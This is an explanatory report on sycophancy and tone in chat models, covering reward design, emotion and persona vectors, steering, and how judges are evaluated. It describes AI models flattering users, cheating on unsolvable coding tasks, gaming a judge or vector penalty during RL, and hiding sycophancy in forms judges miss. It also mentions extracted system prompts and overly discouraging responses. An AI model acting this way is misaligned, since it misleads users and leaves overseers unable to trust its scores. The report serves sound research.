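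| Rate (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a suggested wrong answer | 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Dishonesty on MASK | 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Validates a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Answers differently to users with opposite beliefs | 0.36 | not reported | 0.35 / 0.38 |

xAI credits better training against sycophancy for the improvement on delusions. During RL, a model judge looks for harmful behavior and lowers the reward of rollouts that contain it. But the last row of the table hardly moved. In that test, xAI adds opposite beliefs to the same question, such as that aliens are or aren't real, and checks whether the responses differ substantially. The model had learned to resist wrong suggestions on factual questions while still adjusting to users' opinions about as much as before. The fall in dishonesty is also hard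 to interpret, because xAI used a modified version of MASK for Grok 4.20.

The card doesn't measure warmth, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Grok 4.20 stayed as warm as Grok 4.1 while becoming less sycophantic. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports even lower rates of sycophancy (0.04%) and dishonesty (1.90%), but it uses a different sycophancy test and no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

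### Why warmth and accuracy conflict

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate warmth with accommodation from human writing. People who want to preserve a relationship soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradiction. A model pretrained on their conversations learns warm wording and accommodating content together, so training that increases one also increases the other. The results with warm system prompts support this explanation, since a prompt can only draw on associations the model already has.

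However, the association varies a good deal between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models personas that varied in agreeableness and measured how sycophantic the models became. Agreeable personas made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B much more sycophantic but had far less effect on Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B, and in some models the relationship was absent or reversed. Pretraining texts overlap heavily between developers, so human writing probably doesn't fully explain the association.

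Another possibility is that raters reward warmth over correctness. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views helps predict which response people prefer. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), RL turns such a preference into more sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, which can happen even if they score lower on average.

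The formula for the best achievable model shows how. Training multiplies the odds of a sycophantic response by

average of exp(reward / β) over sycophantic responses ÷ the same average over the others

Suppose honest responses always score 0.6, while sycophantic ones score 1 half the time, when the rater enjoys the flattery, and 0 the other half, when the rater sees through it. Sycophantic responses then average 0.5, which is lower than the honest score. With β at 0.5, the numerator is (7.39 + 1) / 2, or 4.19, and the denominator is 3.32, so the odds of sycophancy still rise by a factor of 1.26. With β at 0.2, they rise by a factor of 3.7. Lowering β weakens the KL penalty, which gives the highest scores more weight, and in this example only sycophantic responses get the highest scores.

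The Oxford study used no raters or rewards during fine-tuning, so rater preferences can't have directly affected the results. But all five models had already been through post-training, and fine-tuning for warmth could have strengthened a habit they learned then.

The third explanation, from Shi and colleagues, is that fine-tuning is imprecise and damages abilities the training data doesn't use. This explains the general losses in their own experiment well. It explains the Oxford results less well, because cold training on the same conversations did little harm and the damage from warm training grew when users were sad or mistaken. The three explanations are compatible, and all of them could apply when a developer fine-tunes a model for warmth after training it on human preferences.

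### Rewarding warmth and accuracy together

None of these explanations implies that a warm model must be inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, and optimizing for warmth and accuracy at once.

How a developer combines the two scores matters, as it did in the water bottle example. If warmth and accuracy have equal weight, a warm wrong answer can earn as much reward as a plain right one, and then RL won't favor the right one. A veto on false statements would prevent that. Shi and colleagues list RL with a mixed reward for empathy and correctness as future work, so it still needs a direct test. But OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits suggests that rewarding truthfulness in a small part of the training data can reduce sycophancy elsewhere.

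A developer can also vary a model's warmth with the type of conversation. Shi and colleagues used SFT to train models to be direct about mathematics, firm when correcting users, professional about medicine and warm in emotional support. On MASK, these models were more honest than the uniformly warm ones in all three cases. In Llama, the share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, but the model still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. The firm examples included corrections of mistaken users, so some of the benefit may come from their content rather than their tone.

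A prompt can achieve part of this with less effort. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every conversation, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm only in response to emotional content, it scored 75%. But in counseling, this selective prompt made the model slightly less empathetic than a prompt that told it to avoid emotional language, apparently because the model was too literal in following the selective prompt's instruction to leave out unnecessary warmth.

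These remedies work best where a grader can check the answer. A quarrel between siblings has no answer to check against, and the Reddit verdicts that Zhang and colleagues used are only the majority opinion of strangers who heard one side. For such conversations, the researchers recommend that developers treat the mix of users behind a reward as a training setting and publish it. Developers can also separately measure how often the model endorses people who are at fault, including those who asked for the truth.

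## Cynical, blunt and cold tones

In the Oxford study, colder fine-tuning harmed accuracy less than warmer fine-tuning did. This doesn't by itself show that developers should make chat models less friendly, because models can be unfriendly in several ways. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a wedding speech that takes 25 minutes to read aloud.

| Tone | Response |
|---|---|
| Blunt | "It's far too long. Cut it to five minutes." |
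| Cold | "The speech lasts 25 minutes. Five is typical. Remove four of the five stories." |
| Cynical | "The guests are there for the bar, and you'll be standing in front of it for 25 minutes. Cut it to five." |
| Harsh | "This is embarrassing, and nobody will sit through it. Cut it to five minutes." |

All four responses give the same advice. The blunt response states its criticism without softening it, and the cold one shows no emotion. The cynical one assumes guests care more about drinks than about the couple. The harsh one adds criticism that doesn't help the user fix anything.

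A response can be both cynical and warm. When TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* combined the Cynical preset with extra warmth, ChatGPT mocked people's plans for January as "adorable optimism" and then told the user to be gentler with themselves.

There is little public evidence about using RL to train these tones. The clearest case is Anthropic's Constitutional AI models, which became harsh by accident. Moonshot's rubrics for Kimi K2 penalized hedging, which pushes a model toward bluntness, but the company did not publish a test that isolated this effect. The Oxford study trained its cold models with SFT, and Open Character Training used DPO and SFT to train its sarcastic persona. Much of the remaining evidence is about prompts.

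### ChatGPT's Cynic preset

OpenAI introduced Cynic on August 7, 2025, along with GPT-5 and three other presets: Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says the presets were made possible by better steerability, meaning that the model follows instructions about its behavior more closely. OpenAI has confirmed a special reward only for the nerdy personality, so Cynic is mainly evidence about how prompting affects tone.

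Accounts of Cynic's instructions come from users who extracted system prompts from ChatGPT, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. *system prompts leaks*, a guide to a collection of such prompts, summarizes Cynic as "sarcasm with hidden warmth" that gives way to real care on sensitive topics. If that is accurate, Cynic was gentler than Monday, an earlier sarcastic persona in ChatGPT. trojblue (2025) posted instructions for Monday, also unconfirmed, that tell the model to doubt that users are worth its time and to be "somewhat mean" to them, while still giving them high-quality help.

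In *I Tried Out ChatGPT's New Personalities, and It Mocked Me*, Reed asked each preset about college football, Shakespeare and a cat that woke him at 3 a.m. Cynic told him that "human hope is adorable" and dismissed his team's preseason ranking as "arguably a participation trophy". He found the content of the answers basically the same as with the default personality. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 just got 4 new personalities*, Cynic correctly explained why the sky is blue, then asked "Happy now?" Listener gave the same explanation but began by calling the question great, which would have scored 0 on Rubicon's defense rubric.

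OpenAI said that all four presets met or exceeded its internal standard for reducing sycophancy, but it didn't publish their scores or say what the standard was. It also didn't report whether Cynic criticized users too much. A sycophancy test may not detect this, because a model that scorned every idea would probably do very well on a test that counts only flattery.

OpenAI renamed the preset Cynical in November 2025, and it has outlasted Nerdy. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) still listed it in October 2026 as one of six alternatives to the default. OpenAI describes its tone as irreverent but "not hostile". In one of the company's examples, a user worries because somebody read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. Cynical's response is sarcastic but more comforting than that of Efficient, the successor to Robot. Cynical jokes that people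 ignore their own laundry for longer than that, but also says that the silence doesn't reflect the user's worth. Efficient replies, "You are assuming intent from silence."

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Prompting shows that a model can produce a tone on request, but not how training changes its default tone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this change by searching Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of internal activity linked to 171 emotion words, such as "brooding", "playful" and "spiteful".

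For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion. The instructions prohibited the word itself and its direct synonyms. The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They calculated:

emotion vector = average activity over that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions

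The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, because some of these patterns had nothing to do with emotion. This gave them a vector for each word, which is a direction in the model's internal activity. The more closely the model's current activity points in that direction, the more active the vector is.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, and only the dose varied. As the dose approached lethal levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active, according to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study.

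Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activity of emotion vectors just before each response began, in both the pretrained base model and the post-trained one. Post-training increased activity for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad". It reduced activity for "enthusiastic", "playful" and "exuberant", but also for "spiteful" and "obstinate". The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally difficult questions (correlation 0.90), so the shift toward somber emotions extended beyond sad subjects.

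The responses changed too. When a user called the model "basically perfect", the base model said it was flattered, then denied it was perfect. The finished model said that the description wasn't accurate and that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". This tone is more reserved but not cynical, and the drop in "spiteful" suggests that it isn't hostile. It isn't entirely cold either, since the vectors for "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active in both models when a user described cutting off friends and family in favor of the chatbot.

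These measurements cover all of post-training and can't isolate the effect of any one reward. A reward that penalized flattery could have made the model more reserved, but so could SFT on reserved examples, or a reward for something else that happened to favor serious responses. The researchers also took vectors from the finished model and assumed they had the same meaning in the base model. The RL transcripts they examined show when the vectors were active, but not what the rewards changed. "Angry" was active during refusals of harmful requests, and "frustrated" was active when a program's interface failed to respond as expected.

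Other researchers question what the vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these word vectors could also identify the emotion in a story that never named it, because the story's other words indicate the emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the possibility that the model's vectors partly track situations, which people happen to describe in emotional language. Under either interpretation, higher activity for "brooding" might mean only that the model is about to use more somber words or is treating the conversation as serious.

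That change would still be relevant to the study of tone. It matters more to anyone who wants to know whether the model feels something. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it does, and *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of such evidence, quotes their caution that the results show representations of emotion concepts, not humanlike feelings.

### Less flattery, more harshness

The researchers also steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector while it wrote, and scored its responses for sycophancy and harshness (unnecessary criticism or negativity). The word-vector critique doesn't apply to these results because steering changes what the model writes.

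Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. They say they painted a flood six months before it happened and are now afraid to paint disasters. These are the responses, with each vector added or subtracted at a tenth of the typical strength of the model's internal activity:

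| Steering | Response |
|---|---|
| None | Explains coincidence and faulty memory, suggests a dated test, and says the fear is worth addressing |
| "Loving" added | Calls the paintings a "profound gift" and suggests painting hopeful scenes |
| "Loving" subtracted | Gives much the same explanations and test, but more bluntly and without acknowledging the fear |
| "Calm" subtracted | Swears, declares that the user is having a mental breakdown, and orders them in capitals to see a psychiatrist |

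The unsteered response was already honest. Subtracting "loving" made it somewhat less kind without correcting any error, and subtracting "calm" introduced an error, a diagnosis of psychosis that a few sentences about paintings can't support.

The "loving" vector may encourage sycophancy partly through vocabulary. Its most direct effects on the next word include making "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly" less likely, and a model needs such words to express doubt about a claim. The researchers did not test whether those words account for the change in sycophancy.

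Sofroniew and colleagues recommend training models to disagree honestly and warmly, as a trusted adviser would. They found a trade-off when they pushed a finished model along a single direction. Training can change many things at once, so it may be able to reduce both faults.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less, partly with a reward signal that penalized sycophancy. It reported that sycophantic responses to prompts designed to elicit them fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI said the new model was "less effusively agreeable" and used fewer unnecessary emojis. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction, but predicted that the model would feel like "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence".

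TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* reports that many users disliked GPT-5's more functional tone, especially those who had used ChatGPT for emotional support. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, and the backlash forced it to restore access for paying users.

The complaints don't show how much of the problem was tone. On his blog page *32 posts tagged “ai-personality”*, Willison identified the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint in an online Q&A with OpenAI's staff, but people who had grown used to one model might have objected to any replacement. People who post complaints are also not a random sample of users.

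OpenAI responded by making GPT-5 friendlier. *ChatGPT artık kullanıcılara iltifat etmeye başlayacak* (Can, 2026), a Turkish news article, describes the change as adding small compliments for users who found the model cold. OpenAI then described GPT-5.1, released that November, as more conversational than its earlier chat model. In December it added the separate control for warmth. *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the new controls were a response to feedback that earlier models were either too sycophantic or "too cold and transactional". With these controls, OpenAI doesn't have to find one tone that satisfies both groups of users, but it still has to choose a default.

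By October 2026, ChatGPT's default tone no longer seemed cold to everyone. Komando wrote that when users ask whether a plan is good, ChatGPT opens with a compliment, which makes them read the rest too favorably. In the same month, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report, said that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. Some users still complain of flattery, although TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reached a different conclusion after five tests.

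Other complaints in 2026 were about a tone that was too casual. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT had begun swearing unprovoked in ordinary conversations. The reports coincided with free users' move to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. Swearing can make a response sound harsher or friendlier, and the article says some users noticed livelier language and more slang.

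### Is an unfriendly tone more honest?

A harsh tone doesn't show that a model is giving something up to tell the truth, though people often trust critics more than flatterers because critics seem to have less to gain. For example, if a user asks whether generic ibuprofen works as well as a famous brand, a cynical model might answer "You get what you pay for". That sounds worldly, but it is wrong because both contain the same drug. A warm model that wants to reassure a thrifty user would happen to give the right answer.

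Reed found an error of this kind with Cynic selected. ChatGPT placed four of Alabama's football games in September, although they were spread over four months. He doesn't say whether the default made the same mistake, so the sarcasm may not have caused it, but it didn't prevent it. Komando also says that being blunter doesn't make a chatbot smarter.

GPT-5 was less effusive than GPT-4o, and with web search its responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error. But it was a new model with different training throughout, so the comparison doesn't show that the change in tone improved accuracy. The Oxford study's cold models are better evidence of the effect of tone, though they were trained on neutral responses. Training on sarcastic or hostile ones might have a different effect.

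An unfriendly tone can also be sycophantic when it targets someone else. If a user complains that their manager took credit for their work, the reply "Of course he did, managers always do" is cynical about the manager but flatters the user.

Something similar happened to Grok in July 2025, though the cause was its system prompt rather than training. The prompt told the model that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering. In a statement that Willison quotes, Grok's account on X blamed these and a related instruction for responses that reinforced users' existing leanings, including hate speech. The model was being offensive while still agreeing with its users. Monday's reported instructions had a milder version of this flaw. They told the model not to try to change anyone's mind, so it would mock mistaken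 users without correcting them.

A composed tone also doesn't show that a model is being honest. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete without cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they added it. In one published example of the cheating, the text showed no clear sign of emotion. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but in that case the model wrote outbursts in capitals. The researchers warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might teach it to conceal them.

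### Measuring too much criticism

The signal-detection method that Zhang and colleagues applied to Reddit conflicts can illustrate overcorrection. Suppose a developer makes the original model from their experiment more critical without improving its judgment, which lowers both z values by 0.7.

| | Original model | More critical model |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses posters at fault | 34% | 13% |
| Endorses posters not at fault | 61% | 34% |
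| Disagrees with readers' verdicts overall | about 37% | about 40% |

The figures in the second column are invented, but they show how a one-sided test can mislead. A developer who looked only at the posters at fault would see undeserved endorsement fall by more than half. They would miss that the model also found fault with two thirds of the people who had done nothing wrong, and that its verdicts were slightly worse overall.

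Published measurements of excessive criticism are much rarer than measurements of sycophancy. Willison quotes an Anthropic study in which a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). The classifier's criteria were willingness to push back, praise in proportion to merit, and frank speech. Only the praise criterion could easily count against an overly critical model, and the published rates cover only sycophancy.

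The evaluation that Sofroniew and colleagues used is more balanced because it scores harshness separately. Without that second score, subtracting "loving" would have looked like a pure improvement. But harshness only describes how a response is worded, and a polite response can still be contrarian. To measure contrarianism, a developer could have users state both true and false beliefs, and count how often the model disputes the true ones. Running this test before and after RL with a reward for bluntness or cynicism would show whether the model had become better at recognizing mistakes or just more likely to disagree.

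## Detecting and correcting an unwanted tone

A developer who measures tone only at the end of training can learn that something went wrong, but not when. To find out when, the developer can save the model at regular intervals (each saved version is called a checkpoint), have every checkpoint answer the same prompts, and compare the responses. Suppose that, out of 500 responses, the share that open with "Great question" is 2% at step 100, 3% at step 200 and 9% at step 300. The first rise is only five responses and could easily be chance, but the second is too large for that. The developer can then resume training from step 200 with a different reward.

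To find out why a model overuses a phrase, the developer can compare the scores of responses with and without it, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. The developer can then add a criterion against the phrase, as Rubicon's defense rubric did for praise. Phrase counts don't reveal a broader shift in tone. To detect one, the developer needs a model judge that scores qualities such as flattery and harshness, or a test of which traits the model chooses to show, like the one in Open Character Training.

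Fixed prompts soon stop resembling what users write. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses recent conversations instead. Before release, the company removed identifying details from conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking, then had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final response in each. It used automatic labels to estimate how often the new model would produce prohibited or deceptive content. The same procedure could count flattery or overused words. OpenAI calls it experimental and says the estimates sometimes have significant biases. Measuring tone this way may add another bias, because the old model wrote the earlier responses in each conversation. If the new model copies their style, as Meta's characters copied emojis, the test will understate how much the tone has changed.

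### Extracting a persona vector

Judges and phrase counts examine text. A persona vector measures a trait in the model's internal activity. Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It resembles the emotion vectors that Anthropic later extracted from stories, but it compares responses written under opposite instructions:

1. A language model receives the name and description of a trait, and writes five pairs of opposing system prompts and a set of questions. For sycophancy, one prompt says to please the user even at the expense of accuracy, and its partner says to be accurate even if that means disagreeing.
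2. The model under study answers the questions with each prompt.
3. A judge discards responses that didn't follow their prompt, such as an honest one written under the instruction to flatter.
4. At each layer of the network, the researchers average the model's activity over the tokens of the remaining responses and calculate:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

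To score a new response, researchers average its activity in the same way and measure how far it extends in the direction of the vector, which is called the projection. Real activity consists of thousands of numbers per layer, but this example uses two. If the average activity is (5, 2) for sycophantic responses and (2, −2) for non-sycophantic ones, subtracting the second from the first gives the vector (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A new response with activity (4, 1) has a projection of (4 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5, or 3.2. Another with activity (2, 0) has a projection of 1.2, so it is less sycophantic by this measure.

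Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly with three traits: sycophancy, evil and a tendency to hallucinate. They fine-tuned the models on many datasets that contained these traits or other faults to different degrees. The more a model's activity had shifted along a vector, the more its responses showed the corresponding trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. All of this training was SFT, so the results don't show whether the vectors are as reliable after RL.

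Someone also has to suspect a trait before extracting a vector for it. A developer would probably think of sycophancy, but hardly of goblins.

### Flagging training data

Persona vectors can also identify troublesome examples before training. For each prompt in an SFT dataset, the original model writes its own response, and the developer compares the two projections:

projection difference = projection of the training response − projection of the model's own response

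If the training response has a sycophancy projection of 3.2 and the model's own response to the same prompt has one of 1.2, the difference is 2.0, so training on the example would probably make the model more sycophantic. The model's own response is used as the baseline because any model will tend to agree with the user on some prompts, and training on a response with a high projection changes the model little if its own response would have had a similar one.

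Chen and colleagues used the average difference over a dataset to help predict how SFT would change a model, and the difference for each example to identify which ones to remove. In real chat logs, the method found examples that a model judge had not flagged. For instance, requests for romantic role-play tended to score high for sycophancy, although few people would look for flattery there. The method requires generating an extra response for every prompt in the dataset.

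RL has no fixed set of responses to screen in advance, but a developer could still screen rollouts before reusing them for SFT. Such reuse is one way the goblins reached GPT-5.5.

### Steering during training

Once a model has learned an unwanted trait, a developer can subtract some of the trait's vector from the model's activity as it writes a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this use alongside monitoring. The subtraction also changes activity that the model needs for other things. Chen and colleagues found that subtracting more suppressed the traits further but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

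Their alternative, preventative steering, does the reverse. They added the vector for the unwanted trait while the model was being fine-tuned, then removed it afterward:

during SFT: activity + α × persona vector

after SFT: activity alone

Steering a model toward sycophancy during SFT can keep it from becoming sycophantic, because SFT changes the weights only to reduce the difference between what the model would write and what the examples contain. Suppose that imitating a flattering dataset requires a shift of 2 units along the sycophancy vector. If steering supplies 1.5 of them, the weights only have to supply the other 0.5, and only that 0.5 remains when the developer removes the vector. In the experiments, steering during training limited the traits and lowered MMLU scores less than steering the finished model did.

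The explanation depends on the model having fixed examples to imitate. In RL, adding the sycophancy vector would also make the rollouts more sycophantic, and a grader that scores flattery highly might then reward them. Chen and colleagues did not test preventative steering with RL, and its success with SFT is only weak evidence that it would work there.

### Is there one direction for sycophancy?

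Persona vectors rely on the assumption that a trait corresponds to a single direction in the model's activity, and steering experiments give mixed support for this. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested. The reductions tended to be largest where sycophancy had been highest, including on prompts that cited several authorities, which had pushed two Llama models above 90%.

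*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) got better results from steering attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, than from steering other parts of the network. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction that corresponds to giving in when a user objects and found none that worked in either model. It also presents evidence that sycophancy is several distinct behaviors. If so, a vector extracted from flattering opinions could fail to detect sycophancy in a model that never flatters but drops a correct answer at the first objection.

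The format of a test can also create an apparent effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that part of steering's effect in a multiple-choice test was to push models toward a particular answer letter. Steering only the model's own turn removed that push and left a small effect in the expected direction in two models and none in the third.

Reducing sycophancy may not require a vector made for that purpose. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for roles, extracted without sycophancy in mind. Those for doubtful and critical roles achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction achieved by a vector targeting sycophancy, and they preserved accuracy when the user was right.

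### Sycophancy as a negative reward

In RL, the most direct correction is to score each rollout for sycophancy and subtract the score:

reward = other rewards − λ × sycophancy score

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the invented example about GPT-4o, a flattering response received a reward of 0.69 and an honest one 0.68. If a judge gives them sycophancy scores of 0.6 and 0.1, and λ is 0.1, the totals become 0.63 and 0.67, so the honest response scores higher.

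OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o failure included changing the system prompt. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that this is easy but has a more limited effect than changing post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. It has not published how much weight the signal was given.

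| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5 main | 0.052 | −64% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 0.040 | −72% |

OpenAI also sampled responses from early A/B tests with real users. The main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users, so the improvement wasn't limited to offline prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. The reduction is more impressive because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn in April.

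The production figures are relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy was. A 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also didn't publish a version of GPT-5 trained without this reward, or state in the card whether the same grader produced both the training scores and the test results.

Later cards do not directly continue these figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, has no sycophancy evaluation, and neither does the list of alignment tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. The nearest measure in the August card is emotional reliance, which OpenAI tests in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad responses. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the company's policy in 96.1% of its messages, compared with 98.9% for the previous model, but OpenAI did not consider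 the difference statistically significant. Compliance on self-harm fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and it says it will investigate the discrepancy. A model can comply with these policies and still flatter people, so these scores are a poor substitute for a sycophancy test.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. This doesn't prove that the drop in sycophancy caused the rise in wet blanket responses.

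### A penalty for mirroring emotions

A sycophancy penalty usually depends on a judge's opinion of the whole response. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a narrower penalty on matching the user's emotions. They argue that adult raters reward comfort, while adolescents need some friction to learn to manage their own feelings. Their formula is:

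reward = helpfulness − λ × max(0, similarity − τ)

A sentiment model based on 124 million tweets converts the user's message and the response into lists of numbers. Similarity measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. With λ at 0.1 and the threshold τ at 0.3, a similarity of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.05. A similarity of 0.2 is below the threshold, so it receives no penalty.

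The penalty for sounding like the user is called a hinge because it stays flat up to a threshold and then rises. A neutral response falls below the threshold, so it avoids the whole penalty. Without the threshold, a model could keep gaining reward by sounding less and less like the user, until it answered sadness with cheerfulness.

Jiao and colleagues offer the two values as a "theoretical baseline". The largest possible penalty is 0.07, but even a small penalty can have a large effect when β is low. With β at 0.1, a penalty of 0.05 multiplies the odds of a mirroring response by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. If the model mirrored the user in half its responses before training, it would do so in about 38% afterward. With β at 0.02, the share would fall to about 8%.

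The penalty can miss sycophancy. If a furious user describes a quarrel with a sister, "You did nothing wrong" may be calm enough to avoid the penalty, whatever the user did. The formula may also penalize the model for sharing the pleasure of a user who has just passed an exam and deserves congratulations. Jiao and colleagues discuss the objection that an unemotional model may seem cold and drive away anxious users before it can help them, and reply that relief in the moment is a poor measure of long-term benefit. A lower similarity score wouldn't settle this disagreement, so their proposal needs a trial that follows young users over time.

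### A student test of text against activity

Chen and colleagues showed that activity and behavior move together during SFT. A project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning tested whether they still do when RL penalizes sycophancy. It is student work on one small model and one trait, so its results are preliminary, but the design is useful.

The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 science questions, each with two possible answers. In every prompt, the user said they were pretty sure of the wrong one. One reward depended only on whether the model chose the right answer. Another also subtracted a judge's score, from 0 to 100, for how much the response deferred to the user:

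reward = correctness − deference score / 100

The student then used 200 new questions to measure the judge's score and the projection onto a sycophancy vector. In an earlier check, adding twice the vector had raised the judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 while the text stayed coherent, which showed that the vector affected behavior.

| Reward | Change in deference score | Change in projection | Change in accuracy (points) |
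|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −2.97 | −0.06 | +3.5 |
| With judge penalty, first run | −4.43 | +0.29 | +5.0 |
| With judge penalty, second run | −7.48 | +0.22 | +8.0 |
| With judge and vector penalties | −1.69 | −2.76 | +0.5 |

In both runs with the judge penalty, the judge's ratings of deference fell, while projection onto the sycophancy vector rose slightly. The increase was statistically reliable but small, at about a tenth of the normal variation between responses.

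To check whether the model had learned to hide its sycophancy, the student fed the trained model's responses to the original model and measured the projection there. The result was almost the same, 0.32 instead of 0.29, so the change came from the wording of the responses and not from how the trained model processed them. The judge and the vector gave conflicting results for the same text. One possible reason is that the vector came from open-ended questions, often about matters of opinion, while the judge rated deference in short factual explanations. A response that politely acknowledges the user's view before rejecting it could score as sycophantic on one measure and not on the other.

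The student next added the projection to the reward as a second penalty. The projection fell by more than one standard deviation, but the change in the judge's score was no longer significant. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation earned as much reward as reducing the deference score from 100 to 0, and it was easier, so the model learned to do that instead. About a quarter of the fall in the projection came from changes in how the model processed text, which had not happened with the judge penalty alone. A smaller weight on the projection might have worked better, but the student didn't try one.

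The experiment also can't show whether the gains in accuracy came from better judgment or from contradicting the user more often. The user was always wrong and each question had only two possible answers, so a model could have got every question right by contradicting the user every time.

### Why testing needs a different judge

In the student project, GPT-4.1 mini supplied both the penalty during training and the deference score afterward. The training was meant to lower that judge's score, so a lower score is weak evidence that the model had become less sycophantic. The vector was useful as a second check because the first reward didn't include it, but it was no longer independent once the student added it to the reward.

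Reward hacking can make the training judge's scores misleading. Suppose 20 of every 100 responses are sycophantic before training. Ten flatter the user openly, and ten omit a valid criticism. The judge detects only the open flattery.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 10 | 1 |
| Dropped criticism | 10 | 16 |
| Sycophancy according to the training judge | 10% | 1% |
| Actual sycophancy | 20% | 17% |

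The training judge's scores show a 90% reduction in the unwanted tone, but the real reduction is 15%. As with the two judges in *Rubric Dropout*, a second judge would reveal this gap only if it made different mistakes from the first.

Even a very different judge will miss whatever the rubric leaves out if it uses the same rubric as training. A separately written rubric and some human readers make a shared mistake less likely. The same caution applies when a model grades itself. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, the company used to avoid self-grading by having a version of its previous leading model judge each new one. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used both Claude Opus 4.6 and the new model as judges, and found no sign that the new model favored itself. That result is reassuring about self-preference, but a judge that supplied the reward is still not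 independent.

A test judge can also lose its independence gradually. If a developer compares 20 checkpoints and releases the one that the test judge scores highest, the choice will partly reflect that judge's mistakes, even though it never supplied a reward. The developer can avoid this by reserving one judge and one set of prompts for a final test, and not using them to choose between versions. Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o failure, it can stop a launch solely because people who have chatted with the model think it sounds wrong, even if the test results are good.
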